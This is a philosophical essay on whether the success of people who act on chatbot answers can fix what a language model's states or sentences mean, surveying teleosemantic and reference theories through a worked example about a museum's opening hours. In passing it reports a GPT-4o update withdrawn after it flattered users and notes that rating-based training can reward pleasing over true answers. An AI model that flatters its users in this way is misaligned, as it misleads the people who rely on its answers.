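### Are chatbots and readers adapted to each other?

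Millikan requires the producer and consumer to be adapted to each other. She says that in human conversation, speakers keep using forms of words that often enough have the effects they want, and hearers keep responding in the usual way because they often enough benefit from it. According to Mann and Pain, both sides matter because the receiver's function determines which state of affairs the signal should correspond to, and the sender's adaptation to the receiver explains why the signal is supposed to correspond to it. Bees meet the requirement because the dancer and the bees that watch belong to the same colony, so their evolutionary interests coincide.

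The earlier and later layers of a model meet this condition too. Training adjusts them together to reduce the same errors, so the later layers come to use the states that the earlier layers produce. But this adaptation doesn't require readers, and it suits *m* to whatever the training rewards, which might be predicting text.

Readers may adapt to chatbots without the chatbots adapting to them. People learn how to phrase their questions and which answers to check. Ana also relies on habits of understanding English that she learned from other people. These habits help her use *s*, but they don't give the model a function. Similarly, people can learn to tell a tree's age from its rings without giving the rings the function of indicating age.

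For the adaptation to be mutual, readers' responses must also have shaped the model. They did so indirectly through the text it learned from, much of which people wrote for readers who found such writing useful. But a model could learn to imitate this writing without acquiring the function of helping anyone. Feedback on its answers could provide a more direct connection, but the interests of developers and readers may differ more than those of two bees from one colony. A developer may benefit from an answer that pleases Ana on Saturday even if it sends her to a locked door on Monday. A chatbot and its readers can therefore meet Millikan's requirement, but people's use of the chatbot doesn't show that they do.

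### The human user in two accounts of AI

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply teleosemantics to the activations inside language models rather than to the text the models produce. They argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough to provide functions. Training tends to keep weights that reduce the model's errors, and the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing them. They don't think it matters to teleosemantics that training adjusts weights toward fewer errors while mutations are random.

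Goldstein and Levinstein's argument about function gives human users no role as consumers. In their description of post-training, people do rate answers, but the argument doesn't depend on whether anyone acts on an answer. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that a model may represent the world as a means of predicting words. For instance, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook.

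Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers trained separate programs to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or blank, and these programs were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the activations, the model's predicted moves changed too. So although the later layers only had to predict the next move, they used information about the whole board. This is good evidence against the view that a state that helps predict words can only be about words.

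It doesn't settle the case of the museum, however. In Othello, an accurate list of moves fixes the position on the board, whereas text about a museum can be out of date. A state whose function is to predict what people write may therefore perform that function perfectly while the answer is false. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right that predicting text can nevertheless make *m* about the museum, it can do so without Ana, and the reader-success principle is unnecessary.

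Cappelen and Dever give users a possible role in determining what a program's states mean. In their imaginary example, a program called SmartCredit gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, so she doesn't get a mortgage. They ask what could make a state of SmartCredit attribute high risk to Lucie, and suggest that it depends on the state's purpose. That purpose could come from the designers' intentions, from whatever promotes the program's own survival, or from the combined system of humans and AI. They don't choose between these.

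The combined system is the option that could include Ana. If she and the chatbot formed a system for getting her to museums that are open, *m* might play a role like the one the map in a bee's head plays for the bee. But Cappelen and Dever don't explain how such a system would acquire its purpose. On Millikan's account, it would need a history to have one, and Ana may have used the chatbot for the first time this morning.

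Cappelen and Dever also consider users when choosing a theory of content, recommending the theory that gives the most knowledge to the people who interpret the system. Ana's knowledge might then be a reason to adopt a theory on which *m* is about the museum, but that doesn't mean her successful trip gives *m* its content.

Another of their examples is closer to the case of readers who succeed by acting on a model's answers. A bank uses a program to decide which loans to make. The programmers first train it to identify borrowers who will fail to repay, then to reduce the cost of its mistakes, and finally to improve the bank's overall financial health. At this last stage, the bank acts on the program's outputs, and the bank's success or failure shapes the program.

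Cappelen and Dever doubt that the program's "yes" now means that a loan will improve the bank's finances. If a human adviser told us that he looked for loans that were good for the bank, we would still want to know which feature of the loans he was looking for. The bank's goal explains why he looks for that feature, but not what the feature is. Similarly, if a chatbot learned from its readers' success, the content of *m* would be whatever condition explained the success of earlier readers, not that Ana will enjoy her Monday. That condition might or might not concern the museum's opening hours.

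## Checking whether word meaning already explains the reader's success

We can explain how Ana reaches the paintings without appealing to the content of *m*. The sentence *s* means in English that the museum is open on Mondays. Ana understands English and believes what she reads, so she goes on Monday, and because *s* is true, she finds the door open. The state *m* causes *s* to appear on her screen, but it need not be about anything to do that.

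This explanation relies on the truth condition of *s*, so Ana's success can't also give *s* that truth condition on this occasion. The sentence would still be true if she caught a cold and stayed at home, and it would be false if the museum were closed, even if a cleaner let her in.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a real case from a New York Times column by Ezra Klein. Klein needed a camp for his children on two odd days, and GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen options, all of which existed. He enrolled his children in one. His success is good evidence that the names on his screen referred to real camps and that what GPT-5 wrote about the one he chose was true. But if the names did refer to those camps, they did so before he enrolled anyone.

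The explanation works only if *s* has its ordinary meaning. An influential tradition, dating from Paul Grice's work in the 1950s, explains the meaning of words by what speakers intend to communicate. A chatbot may not intend anything, so philosophers who think *s* is meaningful have to explain its meaning another way.

### Meaning without a speaker's intention

Stone and Stojnić argue that even when people speak, what their words mean doesn't depend on matching intentions. Someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may slip and say "rats". The sentence is then about rats, even though the speaker never intended to say "rats", and it is false, so the speaker would lose a point in a quiz.

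Stone and Stojnić hold that what a word means depends on which word the speaker's language system selected and where that word came from. English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, and the one for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. A language model learns to treat them differently because "tennis" and "serve" tend to occur near one and "din" and "banging" near the other. When the model later produces "racket", it selects one of the two. That word's history runs back through the training text to the people who coined it, so the word has its conventional meaning when the model uses it. Stone and Stojnić compare this to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves although the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

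A reader of *s* also has to know which museum it is about. Stone and Stojnić think rules of English settle this kind of question too. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the word "him" refers to Phil if the second half describes a result of the first, and to Stanley if it describes a similar event. If such rules also cover "the museum", that phrase refers to the museum Ana has just asked about, whether or not the chatbot intends this.

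Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, reaches a similar conclusion about names, starting from Saul Kripke's account of reference. On that account, someone names a thing, and other people pick up the name from one another in a chain. Koch imagines Martha, who has lived for years in an isolated community and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist. All she hears about him is the false claim that he was not born in the United States. Yet when she asks who Obama is, she is asking about Obama. A model that has encountered a museum's name only in text could refer to the museum in the same way.

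Kripke required a speaker who borrows a name to intend to use it for the same thing as before. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has therefore left the chain. Koch, who assumes that models have no intentions, replies that this requirement is meant to secure continuity between earlier and later uses. People's intentions secure that continuity, and a model's design does so too, because training fits the model to use words as the training text does.

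Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, extend the idea to whole sentences. They develop a view, based on work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik, on which a model passes on what people have written, as a library or photocopier does, and has no beliefs or intentions of its own. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is about Shakespeare because the original was, even if the page blew into the machine.

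Chatbots, however, often write sentences that nobody has written before, and *s* may be one of them. Lederman and Mahowald respond by imagining a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another from a stored list. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The words inherit their meanings, and the sentence is meaningful as a whole because the program reliably preserves its structure. A program that drew single words at random might produce the same sentence by chance, but they think that sentence would mean nothing as a whole. Language models are more like the name-swapping program, since they produce intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

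### Designers' intentions and the history of words

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model inherits reference in the way Koch describes, because training text supplies only the probabilities of word sequences. Someone could similarly count how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer without caring what either meant. But Wheeler thinks a chatbot's sentences are still true or false, because its designers built it to give true answers, just as thermostats are built to display the temperature. When a bank's computer sends an offer to "Samuel", the name refers to a customer because of the purposes behind the system, even if no employee has a particular Samuel in mind.

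Wheeler's objection to Koch is weaker than it looks. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a photocopier responds only to things like ink, but its copies still mean what the originals meant. So a model's words can keep their meaning even though the model processes them as probabilities. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is poor evidence on a disputed question about reference.

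The appeal to designers has its own problem. Lederman and Mahowald imagine one team building a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another building the same model to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans's view that each name belongs to a practice among the people who use it, with a shared stock of information about the thing named. In the case of a museum's name, staff and visitors deal with the museum directly and can add to the stock, while other people only use what is already there. Evans called the first group producers and the second consumers, though Millikan uses these terms in a different sense. Grindrod counts a language model as a consumer in Evans's sense, like anyone today who talks about Aristotle.

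Evans thought speakers must also intend to take part in the practice, partly because many names have more than one bearer. Grindrod drops this condition and mentions Eliot Michaelson's suggestion that later events, such as how a conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. If Ana's town had two museums with the same name, her next message might settle which one *s* was about. She would then have helped fix the meaning of *s* through what she wrote, not by seeing any paintings.

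Grindrod also applies Millikan's view that forms of words last because they benefit both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. A new use of a word belongs to the same line of descent as earlier uses if the word's function helps explain why it occurs. A sentence that an ant happens to trace in the sand fails this test. Grindrod argues that a language model's output passes, because in pre-training the model picks up what led people to use each word where they did. The function, on this account, explains a model's choice of words differently from a person's.

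On this theory, "open" means what it does partly because of hearers' success. These hearers are the many English speakers who have found doors open after someone told them so. Their success came before Ana's question and helped give the word its meaning, whether or not it also gave *m* a meaning.

### If the sentence means nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that *s* has no meaning, because a meaningful sentence needs a producer with the right intentions. They start from ambiguous words, such as "bat" in "A bat is stuck in the window", which may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Suppose Sita says this because she thinks she sees the animal, while everyone around her can see that it is a cricket bat. They expect that most people would call what she said false, although her listeners would naturally interpret it as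 true.

That is a good reason not to let hearers decide what a sentence means, but a weaker reason to think that the speaker's intentions decide it. Stone and Stojnić could also say that Sita spoke falsely, because she selected the word for the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that nothing in a language model could select one meaning of "bat", because the model encodes the word as the same list of numbers whichever meaning it has. The list is the same only at the first step. Grindrod explains that the later layers of a transformer, the type of network current chatbots use, replace it with one that depends on the surrounding words.

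In their most interesting argument, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, used in the same patterns, but with very different meanings. A model trained on this community's writing would have the same weights and produce the same text, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to what can be understood in English. But a photocopier in that community would also make the same marks as ours, and its copies would mean whatever the community meant by them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies keep the meaning of their originals. Their argument is therefore stronger against the claim that a model understands English than against the claim that *s* has its English meaning.

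Suppose they are right anyway. Then Ana unknowingly pretends that a competent English speaker wrote *s*. This pretence can be useful. If a reader asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because only that meaning answers the question and is likely to teach them something. Ana interprets *s* in the same way.

Her success would then show that the belief she formed, *b*, was true. If many readers succeeded like this, their success would also show that chatbots' answers, read as English, are a good guide to opening hours. But being a good guide would not give *s* a truth condition, since smoke can be a good guide to fire without being a sentence about fire. Without further argument, it would not give *m* one either.

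### New names for new things

The comparison with libraries is harder to maintain when a model introduces a new name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but the training text didn't use it for him, so the model had no earlier reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until the model drew them.

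People might supply the missing reference in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that training on human feedback is essential, because they expect models without it could do the task well enough. The person who typed the request might have intended the new name to refer to whoever fit the description, but a random text generator could have produced the same request.

Lederman and Mahowald consider readers the most promising source of meaning for anyone who wants to keep the library view. Cappelen and Dever's approach, for instance, is to choose the interpretation that gives readers the most knowledge, which here means taking "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. But Lederman and Mahowald object that this approach is too generous. They imagine a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like the English word "rain". People who heard it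 and packed umbrellas would reliably stay dry, but the frog still wouldn't be speaking English. The case also counts against any theory that derives the meaning of words from readers' success alone.

Stone and Stojnić think that "Marion Starlight" can refer to Robespierre without help from readers or anyone's intentions. In their view, if a friend played the same game and wrote a similar description while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, the text would still be about Robespierre, because the facts in it fit him. If they are right, the old words in the description fix what the new name refers to, and readers only have to work it out.

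### What is left for readers' success to do

Readers' success can still help to maintain a linguistic convention, which is a shared way of using words that people could have arranged differently. People who read that a place is open on Mondays and go there on a Monday mostly get in. If they usually found the doors locked, they would stop relying on the words, which might in time acquire another use. Readers of chatbots' answers can help to maintain the convention like anyone else, but a single trip makes almost no difference. If Ana found the museum closed, she would decide that *s* was false, not that "open" had changed its meaning.

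A reader's success can do more to determine a word's meaning when nobody has already settled it. Suppose Ana pastes the museum's calendar into a chat. It shows when school groups are coming and when the staff will lower the blinds in the upstairs gallery. She asks the chatbot to sort the days into groups with made-up labels, and it calls some days "glim" without defining the word. At first, every glim day has raised blinds and no school group, so "glim" could mean either that the blinds are up or that no school group is coming.

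Ana likes to sketch upstairs, and she tries going on glim days.

| Day | Blinds | School group | Chatbot's label | What Ana reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Up | No | Glim | She sketched well |
| Thursday | Down | No | Glim | It was too dark to sketch |
| Saturday | Up | Yes | Not glim | She went anyway and sketched well |

After these reports, the chatbot applies "glim" to every day with raised blinds and to no others. Ana keeps using the word because it now helps her find good light. After some weeks, "Friday is glim" is true if and only if the blinds are up on Friday, and the chatbot can get it wrong by misreading the calendar.

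Tuesday's success fits both meanings, so it could not have settled which one the word has. Settling that took several visits, including a failure, and both Ana and the chatbot had to change what they did as a result. "Glim" also refers to the condition that usually explains Ana's success, not just to the fact that she will sketch well, because that condition keeps the word in use. A day might therefore be glim even if a fire alarm ruins her morning.

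If the chatbot had begun by defining a glim day as one with raised blinds, ordinary English would have fixed the meaning from the start. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by description and that users could then adopt it. Ana's visits would then have tested only whether the chatbot applied its definition correctly.

Stone and Stojnić might say that "glim" had its meaning from the start, even without a definition. They claim that "bromance" referred from its first use to a real kind of friendship between men, whatever its inventor had in mind. If so, Ana's visits would have uncovered the meaning of "glim" instead of settling it. This is plausible if only one feature of the calendar caused the chatbot to choose the label. If both features did, the first uses didn't settle the meaning, and it is hard to see what could have settled it except later events.

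The new convention would be fragile. Koch notes that most current models don't learn from users' messages, so a name that a chatbot picks up from a user keeps its reference only within that chat. The same would be true of "glim", because the chatbot adjusts its use of the word only while Ana's reports are in the text it processes before each answer, and a new chat wouldn't include them. But if Ben and Carla took up the word and wrote about it online, a later model could learn it from them and would inherit its meaning, as it does with older words.

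### From the sentence to the internal state

Even if *s* and "Friday is glim" have truth conditions, the states inside the model that produced them may have none. A photocopier can produce a sentence about Shakespeare even though nothing inside it represents Shakespeare. Stone and Stojnić describe a simple program that answers questions by joining passages from other texts. They call it mindless, and on their view its sentences would be as meaningful as a chatbot's.

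Grindrod argues that a model trained only to predict text can produce meaningful sentences but probably lacks the kind of function that would give its internal states content. Such a model could do just as well on an invented language whose words referred to nothing. Grindrod also finds it odd that later feedback should give the states content, since pre-training explains most of what is impressive about these models, as GPT-3 showed. But a state's function depends on why it persisted, and a small part of its history may explain that. The blink reflex, for example, persisted because of the few blinks that kept something out of the eye.

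Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model could refer to new things if it had beliefs and intentions. They point to interpretationism, the theory that a system has such attitudes if they explain its behaviour well enough. On this theory, the chatbot might believe that the museum is open on Mondays. But the belief would consist in a pattern in its behaviour as a whole and need not correspond to any particular state inside it, so the chatbot could have the belief even if *m* is not about the museum.

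The meaning of *s* would carry over to *m* if the later layers had the function of producing sentences that are true in English. By Papineau's rule, *m* would then represent that the museum is open on Mondays, because that ensures that *s* is true. Wheeler comes closest to providing this function, by holding that the designers intend the whole system to give true answers. But the later layers get any function they have from training, which may have rewarded them for something other than truth, such as producing the words people would probably write or the answers people like.

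## Checking whether earlier readers' success shaped the model

A model's later layers can have the function of producing answers that help readers only if earlier answers helped readers and that help partly explains why the model still answers as it does. Ana's own trip doesn't count, because it happens after the model has answered her.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about SayCan, a 2022 system that joins a language model to a robot body. If someone tells it about a spilled drink, the model breaks the job into simple steps, such as finding a sponge, and the robot carries them out. Nobody trains the language model further on whether the robot succeeds, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Like the robot body, Ana acts on the text that an ordinary chatbot produces, and nothing that happens to her afterwards changes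 the chatbot's weights.

To show that a given model is different, one has to trace a path from earlier readers' results to its weights.

### What makes a way of behaving last

According to Shea's theory, as Williams presents it, three processes can make a disposition last. Natural selection can spread it through a population, as when frogs that are good at catching food leave more descendants. The disposition can also keep the individual that has it alive, as when a frog eats and survives to hunt again. Or an animal can learn from feedback to repeat whatever brought it something good. On this theory, an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. A frog that swallows a flake of soot has therefore failed, because catching food sustained its disposition to snap.

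Learning from feedback is the process that most obviously applies to language models. Williams's example of Poland's capital shows what pre-training rewards. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but the training text still said "Warsaw", training would adjust the weights toward "Warsaw" and treat "Kraków" as an error. Williams concludes that pre-training stabilises a disposition to produce probable text. True answers are a fortunate side effect, because good training text is often true.

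Williams thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of post-training, changes the model's task. Reviewers choose which of two answers they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to score answers in place of a reviewer. Further training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A reviewer who has heard about the move prefers "Kraków" because it is true, so the truth of an answer can help explain why the model gives answers like it. But the reviewer can make this choice without travelling to the Polish parliament, so readers' success in acting on answers may have played no part in shaping the model.

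### Five routes from readers to the weights

Readers' success could reach a model in at least five ways.

| Route | What the developers record | What changes | How close the signal is to success in action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Which answers people prefer | The weights, through a reward signal | People usually rate an answer before anyone acts on it |
| Usage logs | Whether people accept or keep a suggestion | The weights, through a reward signal | Accepting is an action, but its results may come later |
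| Outcome reports | What people say happened when they acted | The weights, if developers train on the reports | Close, if the reports are accurate |
| Choice between versions | Which version people prefer or return to | Which whole set of weights stays in use | Loose, since people return for many reasons |
| Later writing | The text that people publish | The weights of a later model, through pre-training | Indirect, since the training rewards only prediction |

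Ratings are approval feedback, a signal of whether someone liked an answer before its results are known. A paid reviewer can compare two answers about a museum without visiting it. Ana intends to act on the chatbot's answer, but if she gives it a thumbs-up on Saturday, she still doesn't know whether the museum will be open on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal.

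Usage logs record what people do with an answer. Cursor makes a code editor in which a model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company trains this model on users' choices. The training rewards accepted suggestions, penalizes rejected ones, and does neither when the model makes no suggestion. Cursor releases new versions frequently and trains on people's responses to them. It reported that a model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

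In this case earlier users' decisions shaped the weights, but whether their success did depends on what they wanted. A programmer who wants to avoid typing a line succeeds by pressing Tab, but one who wants a working program may discover a fault a week later, after the model has already learned from the acceptance. Developers could get closer to measuring the second kind of success by recording whether the accepted code is still there after a week, although people sometimes leave bad code in place. A chatbot with a button for adding the museum to Ana's calendar would have the same problem. Pressing it would be an action based on the answer, but it would carry no information about the door.

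Outcome reports do carry such information, because they are outcome feedback, a signal of whether the action a reader took on an answer succeeded. Suppose a developer asks people a week later whether they got into the places they had asked about, and trains the model on their replies. The model has two ways of answering questions about opening hours. One follows the hours that appear most often in its training text, and the other gives more weight to the latest notice from the place itself. People who receive answers of the second kind get in more often, so those answers receive more reward. After several rounds of training, the model relies mainly on the second way. Its states about opening hours, including *m*, then exist partly because earlier readers got in. This can be true even if none of those readers asked about Ana's museum, because the training has kept a way of answering that works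 for many museums.

Reports can mislead. People who found a locked door may be more inclined to reply than people whose visit went well, and someone who went to the wrong building may blame the chatbot. Reports also take some effort to collect. The bank in Cappelen and Dever's example can see from its own accounts which borrowers repaid, but a chatbot's developer can't see what Ana does after she closes the chat.

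A company also chooses between whole versions of a model. It may run two versions side by side and keep the one that people return to, or build the next version from it. This resembles persistence in Shea's list, and also natural selection if later versions are built from the one kept. A version can also be dropped, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after complaints that it flattered people.

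The company keeps or drops each version as a whole, which is a problem for this route. Suppose a new version is faster and writes better jokes, but is slightly worse at opening hours. If people prefer it and the company keeps it, its states about opening hours survive too, but readers' visits to museums don't explain why. The choice gives *m* a function only if readers' success with answers of this kind affected which version the company kept. That is plausible for a small product that answers only questions about museums, but much less plausible for a general chatbot.

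Finally, readers' success can shape a later model through what they write. Ana might post a review saying that she went on a Monday and loved the paintings, and a later model might learn from it. Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, gives a larger example, in which settlers on Mars take along a language model trained on Earth. For them, "outside" soon means a lethal near-vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. The associations begin to change only when the settlers' own writing enters a later model's training text.

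If some settlers had followed the model's advice, their misfortune might well appear in that writing. But pre-training would reward the new model for predicting the sentence, whatever had happened to the people in it. Likewise, Ana's review would have the same effect on the weights if its author were a caretaker who had never used a chatbot. Her success provides information for the new model to learn from, but that doesn't make it the reason training keeps a state. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds a further reason for caution, claiming that a model has access to truths about the world only through the people who write training text or give feedback, and that they can easily distort those truths.

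### When Ana comes back to complain

Suppose the museum turns out to be closed. On Monday evening Ana opens the same chat and writes that she found the door locked. The chatbot apologises and corrects its answer. Her message changes the model's activations for the rest of that chat, but not its weights.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model's states can acquire functions within a conversation. Models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. They cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which the prompt paired colour words with numerical codes, such as "cyan" with 0, 100, 100, and the model had to supply further codes. Whether it succeeds depends on the colours themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite a finding by von Oswald and colleagues that networks trained to predict sequences can develop something like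 a learning algorithm, which runs while the network processes a text and doesn't change its weights. If so, the examples in a prompt could select some patterns of activation over others because those patterns suit the task.

Ana's single complaint is a poor example of this. The state behind Saturday's answer was gone before she left home, and it had not been preserved for helping anyone. The state behind the corrected answer arises because she told the model that the museum was closed. She could have prompted the same correction from home by pasting in a line from the museum's website.

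The word "glim" is a better candidate, since the chatbot settled on how to use it only after Ana's reports about her sketching. She mentioned that it had been too dark on Thursday, though, so the chatbot could have worked out from her remarks what she cared about. If she had written only "good" or "bad" after each visit and the chatbot had still come to label days by their blinds, it would have kept one way of labelling and dropped another because of how her visits turned out. That would fit Shea's description of learning from feedback.

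On Shea's theory, a disposition's function depends on what made it stable, and the system needn't store the disposition in any particular place. This is a reply to the objection that nothing in the network has lasted. The network computes its activations afresh as each new message arrives, although it may store some earlier results to save time, and the new disposition depends on Ana's reports remaining in the text. The disposition's short life needn't rule out a function either. Coelho Mollo and Millière, following Shea, hold that even a brief period of learning begins to establish functions.

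So feedback within a conversation could plausibly give short-lived functions to the states that produce later answers in that conversation, but not to the *m* that sent Ana to a locked door, because that state came before any of the feedback.

### The world, or what people believe about it?

In a paper whose final version appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. For text-trained models, the first condition is easier to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it, and a model's links to the world through text are similarly indirect. *Large language models and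 linguistic intentionality* largely agrees, and places the difficulty in the second condition.

To meet the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which are things it achieves by doing so, such as describing the world correctly. Suppose judges prefer whichever of two answers contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. States that carry information about opening hours help to produce the preferred answers, and the training strengthens them for that reason.

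In this example the function comes from the judges' concern for truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training for helpfulness also involves the world, because a helpful answer must actually help people with their goals. That sounds close to the reader-success principle, but a judge who marks an answer as helpful is usually estimating how it would work out for someone like Ana. The judge may estimate well, and the training may improve the model, even if nobody has gone to a museum using the model's answers.

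They also argue, like Goldstein and Levinstein but more tentatively, that pre-training can sometimes be enough. There are countless ways to write that a museum opens on Mondays, and a network can predict them more efficiently by tracking that fact than by memorising each sentence. They find this most plausible in narrow domains with strict rules, such as board games.

Grindrod objects that post-training is too minor a stage to give a model's states content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content doesn't depend on how impressive the system is. Many simple animals have states with content and do nothing very impressive with them.

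*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts the demand for a selection history, but holds that post-training directs a model's states toward human beliefs, including those people express when annotating its answers. The Polish example shows one reason someone might hold this view. A reviewer who hasn't heard about the move to Kraków will still reward "Warsaw", so the capital's location affects the weights only if it first affects what the reviewer believes. Frogs are different, because a fly nourishes a frog whatever anyone believes it to be.

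Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that a developer who cares about accuracy can check the reviewers' judgements and discard the mistaken ones. The more thoroughly the developer checks, the more the facts themselves explain which states survive training. This answer works for only some kinds of training, so the dispute can't be settled the same way for every model.

Readers' results would strengthen the case that the model's states are about the world rather than about what people believe. A locked door stops Ana even if she, the reviewers and everyone online believe that the museum is open. She will form a new belief before she reports the failure, but the door causes that belief. If earlier readers' reports had shaped the model, facts about opening hours would have influenced its weights by affecting whether people who acted on its answers succeeded. Exactly what such reports would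 select for is a separate question, since the success of Ana's morning also depends on the trams and the paintings.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that, at least where understanding is concerned, a system can be competent in ways that matter to the world without having states about the world. A chatbot whose states were only about human beliefs could therefore still be a good guide to museums, as long as people's beliefs about museums were mostly true.

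### Borrowed from the raters

Cojocariu raises a more basic objection to the 2025 version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. In the frog's history, the animal whose states acquire content also goes hungry when those states are wrong. In a chatbot's history, training selects the model's states, but the people who rate its answers are the ones with a connection to the world. The model receives only a number from each rater, which makes similar text more or less likely. It therefore has no connection to the world of its own, only an indirect one through the raters.

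The objection correctly describes how ratings work, but a function can be real even if its standard of success is borrowed. Suppose someone breeds dogs to find truffles, keeping those that lead the way to them. A dog that fails doesn't starve, and a person makes every choice, but it still seems natural to say that the dogs' noses have acquired the function of finding truffles. That function depends on what the breeder checks. If the breeder never dug, and kept the dogs that barked most confidently, they would be selecting for something else.

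Cojocariu could reply that a dog smells the truffle itself, whereas a chatbot processes only text. When a fly leaves a frog's field of view, the signal in the frog's visual system stops, but if the museum changes its hours, nothing happens to *m* until someone writes about the change. Cojocariu describes the model's link to the world as ancestry rather than coupling, and compares the model to a map drawn from other maps.

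That difference also separates the frog from Ana. She got her belief about the museum from a screen, and it too stays the same when the hours change. Cojocariu would say that Ana already had experience of visiting other places when she formed the belief, and holds that language can refer only for creatures with such experience. Someone who accepts this will deny that any amount of training on text can give *m* content about the museum. But neither Millikan's nor Shea's theory includes this requirement.

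Cojocariu's objection also applies to outcome feedback. If a developer trained a model on reports from people who had gone to museums, the model's connection to the world would come from readers instead of raters. Readers would still be the ones who suffer from its mistakes. The choice between versions changes this a little, because a company may withdraw a model whose answers keep sending people to closed museums. The model's survival would then depend on its readers' success, though it still wouldn't have bodily needs that its mistakes could leave unmet.

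### Identical models with different histories

Theories that rely on history have an odd consequence, which philosophers usually illustrate with Swampman, an exact duplicate of a living man created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no past, so on these theories nothing in his head has a function and none of his thoughts are about anything. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* treats the case as a potential counterexample to these theories. It also describes how one could trace a language model's purposes to natural selection through the people who developed its training algorithm, but says a theory of meaning need not include that ancestry.

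Coelho Mollo and Millière construct two versions of the case for language models. In the first, an untrained network's random weights happen to match those of a finished chatbot. They accept that its states are about nothing, because no past process makes some of its answers successes and others failures. In the second, a model has only been pre-trained, but by luck its weights match those of a model that has also been post-trained. Its states can have whatever content pre-training provides, but they lack any content that the post-trained model's states owe to post-training.

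Readers' success gives rise to the same kind of pair. Suppose a developer has trained one chatbot over many rounds on reports of whether people got into museums, and another chatbot has the same weights after pre-training alone. Ana could ask either one, read the same sentence and get into the museum on the same Monday. But only the first chatbot has states that training kept partly because earlier readers succeeded. If that history gives *m* its content, the two chatbots' states differ in content even though the chatbots behave identically.

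Some philosophers will take this as a reason to look for another theory. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues against basing the content of AI systems' states on functions that come from causal history. Experiments on the two chatbots would give identical results, so the difference in content can't help predict what either will do. A defender of the historical theory can reply that functions were never meant to predict behavior. The function of a damaged pineal gland doesn't predict that it will secrete melatonin, but it does explain why we call the gland damaged. Similarly, the first chatbot's history would explain why sending people to a locked door counts as a failure.

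Nobody is likely to meet an accidental duplicate with billions of matching weights, but companies routinely make deliberate copies. A company runs many copies of one chatbot at once, and Ana may be talking to any of them. These copies don't raise the same problem, because the company made them from a trained model. If earlier readers' success helps to explain the original's weights, it also helps to explain the copies' weights.

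The accidental pair shows that someone who has only the file of weights can't establish whether readers' success gave a model's states a function. They would also need records of what the developer measured, when people gave the feedback, and which training or release decisions it affected. Even feedback that changes no weights could matter. The owner of the second chatbot might now test its answers about opening hours on a group of visitors, find that they get in, and keep the model in service for that reason. Its states could then begin to acquire the function that the first chatbot's states already have, while the two files remain identical.

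## Working out which condition the feedback selects for

Feedback from the same readers can train a model to give different answers, depending on when the developer asks for it. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about 100 museums, of which 60 open on Mondays. For each museum, a different reader asks whether it opens on Mondays, hoping that it does. The readers believe the chatbot, so they go if it says "open" and stay at home if it says "closed".

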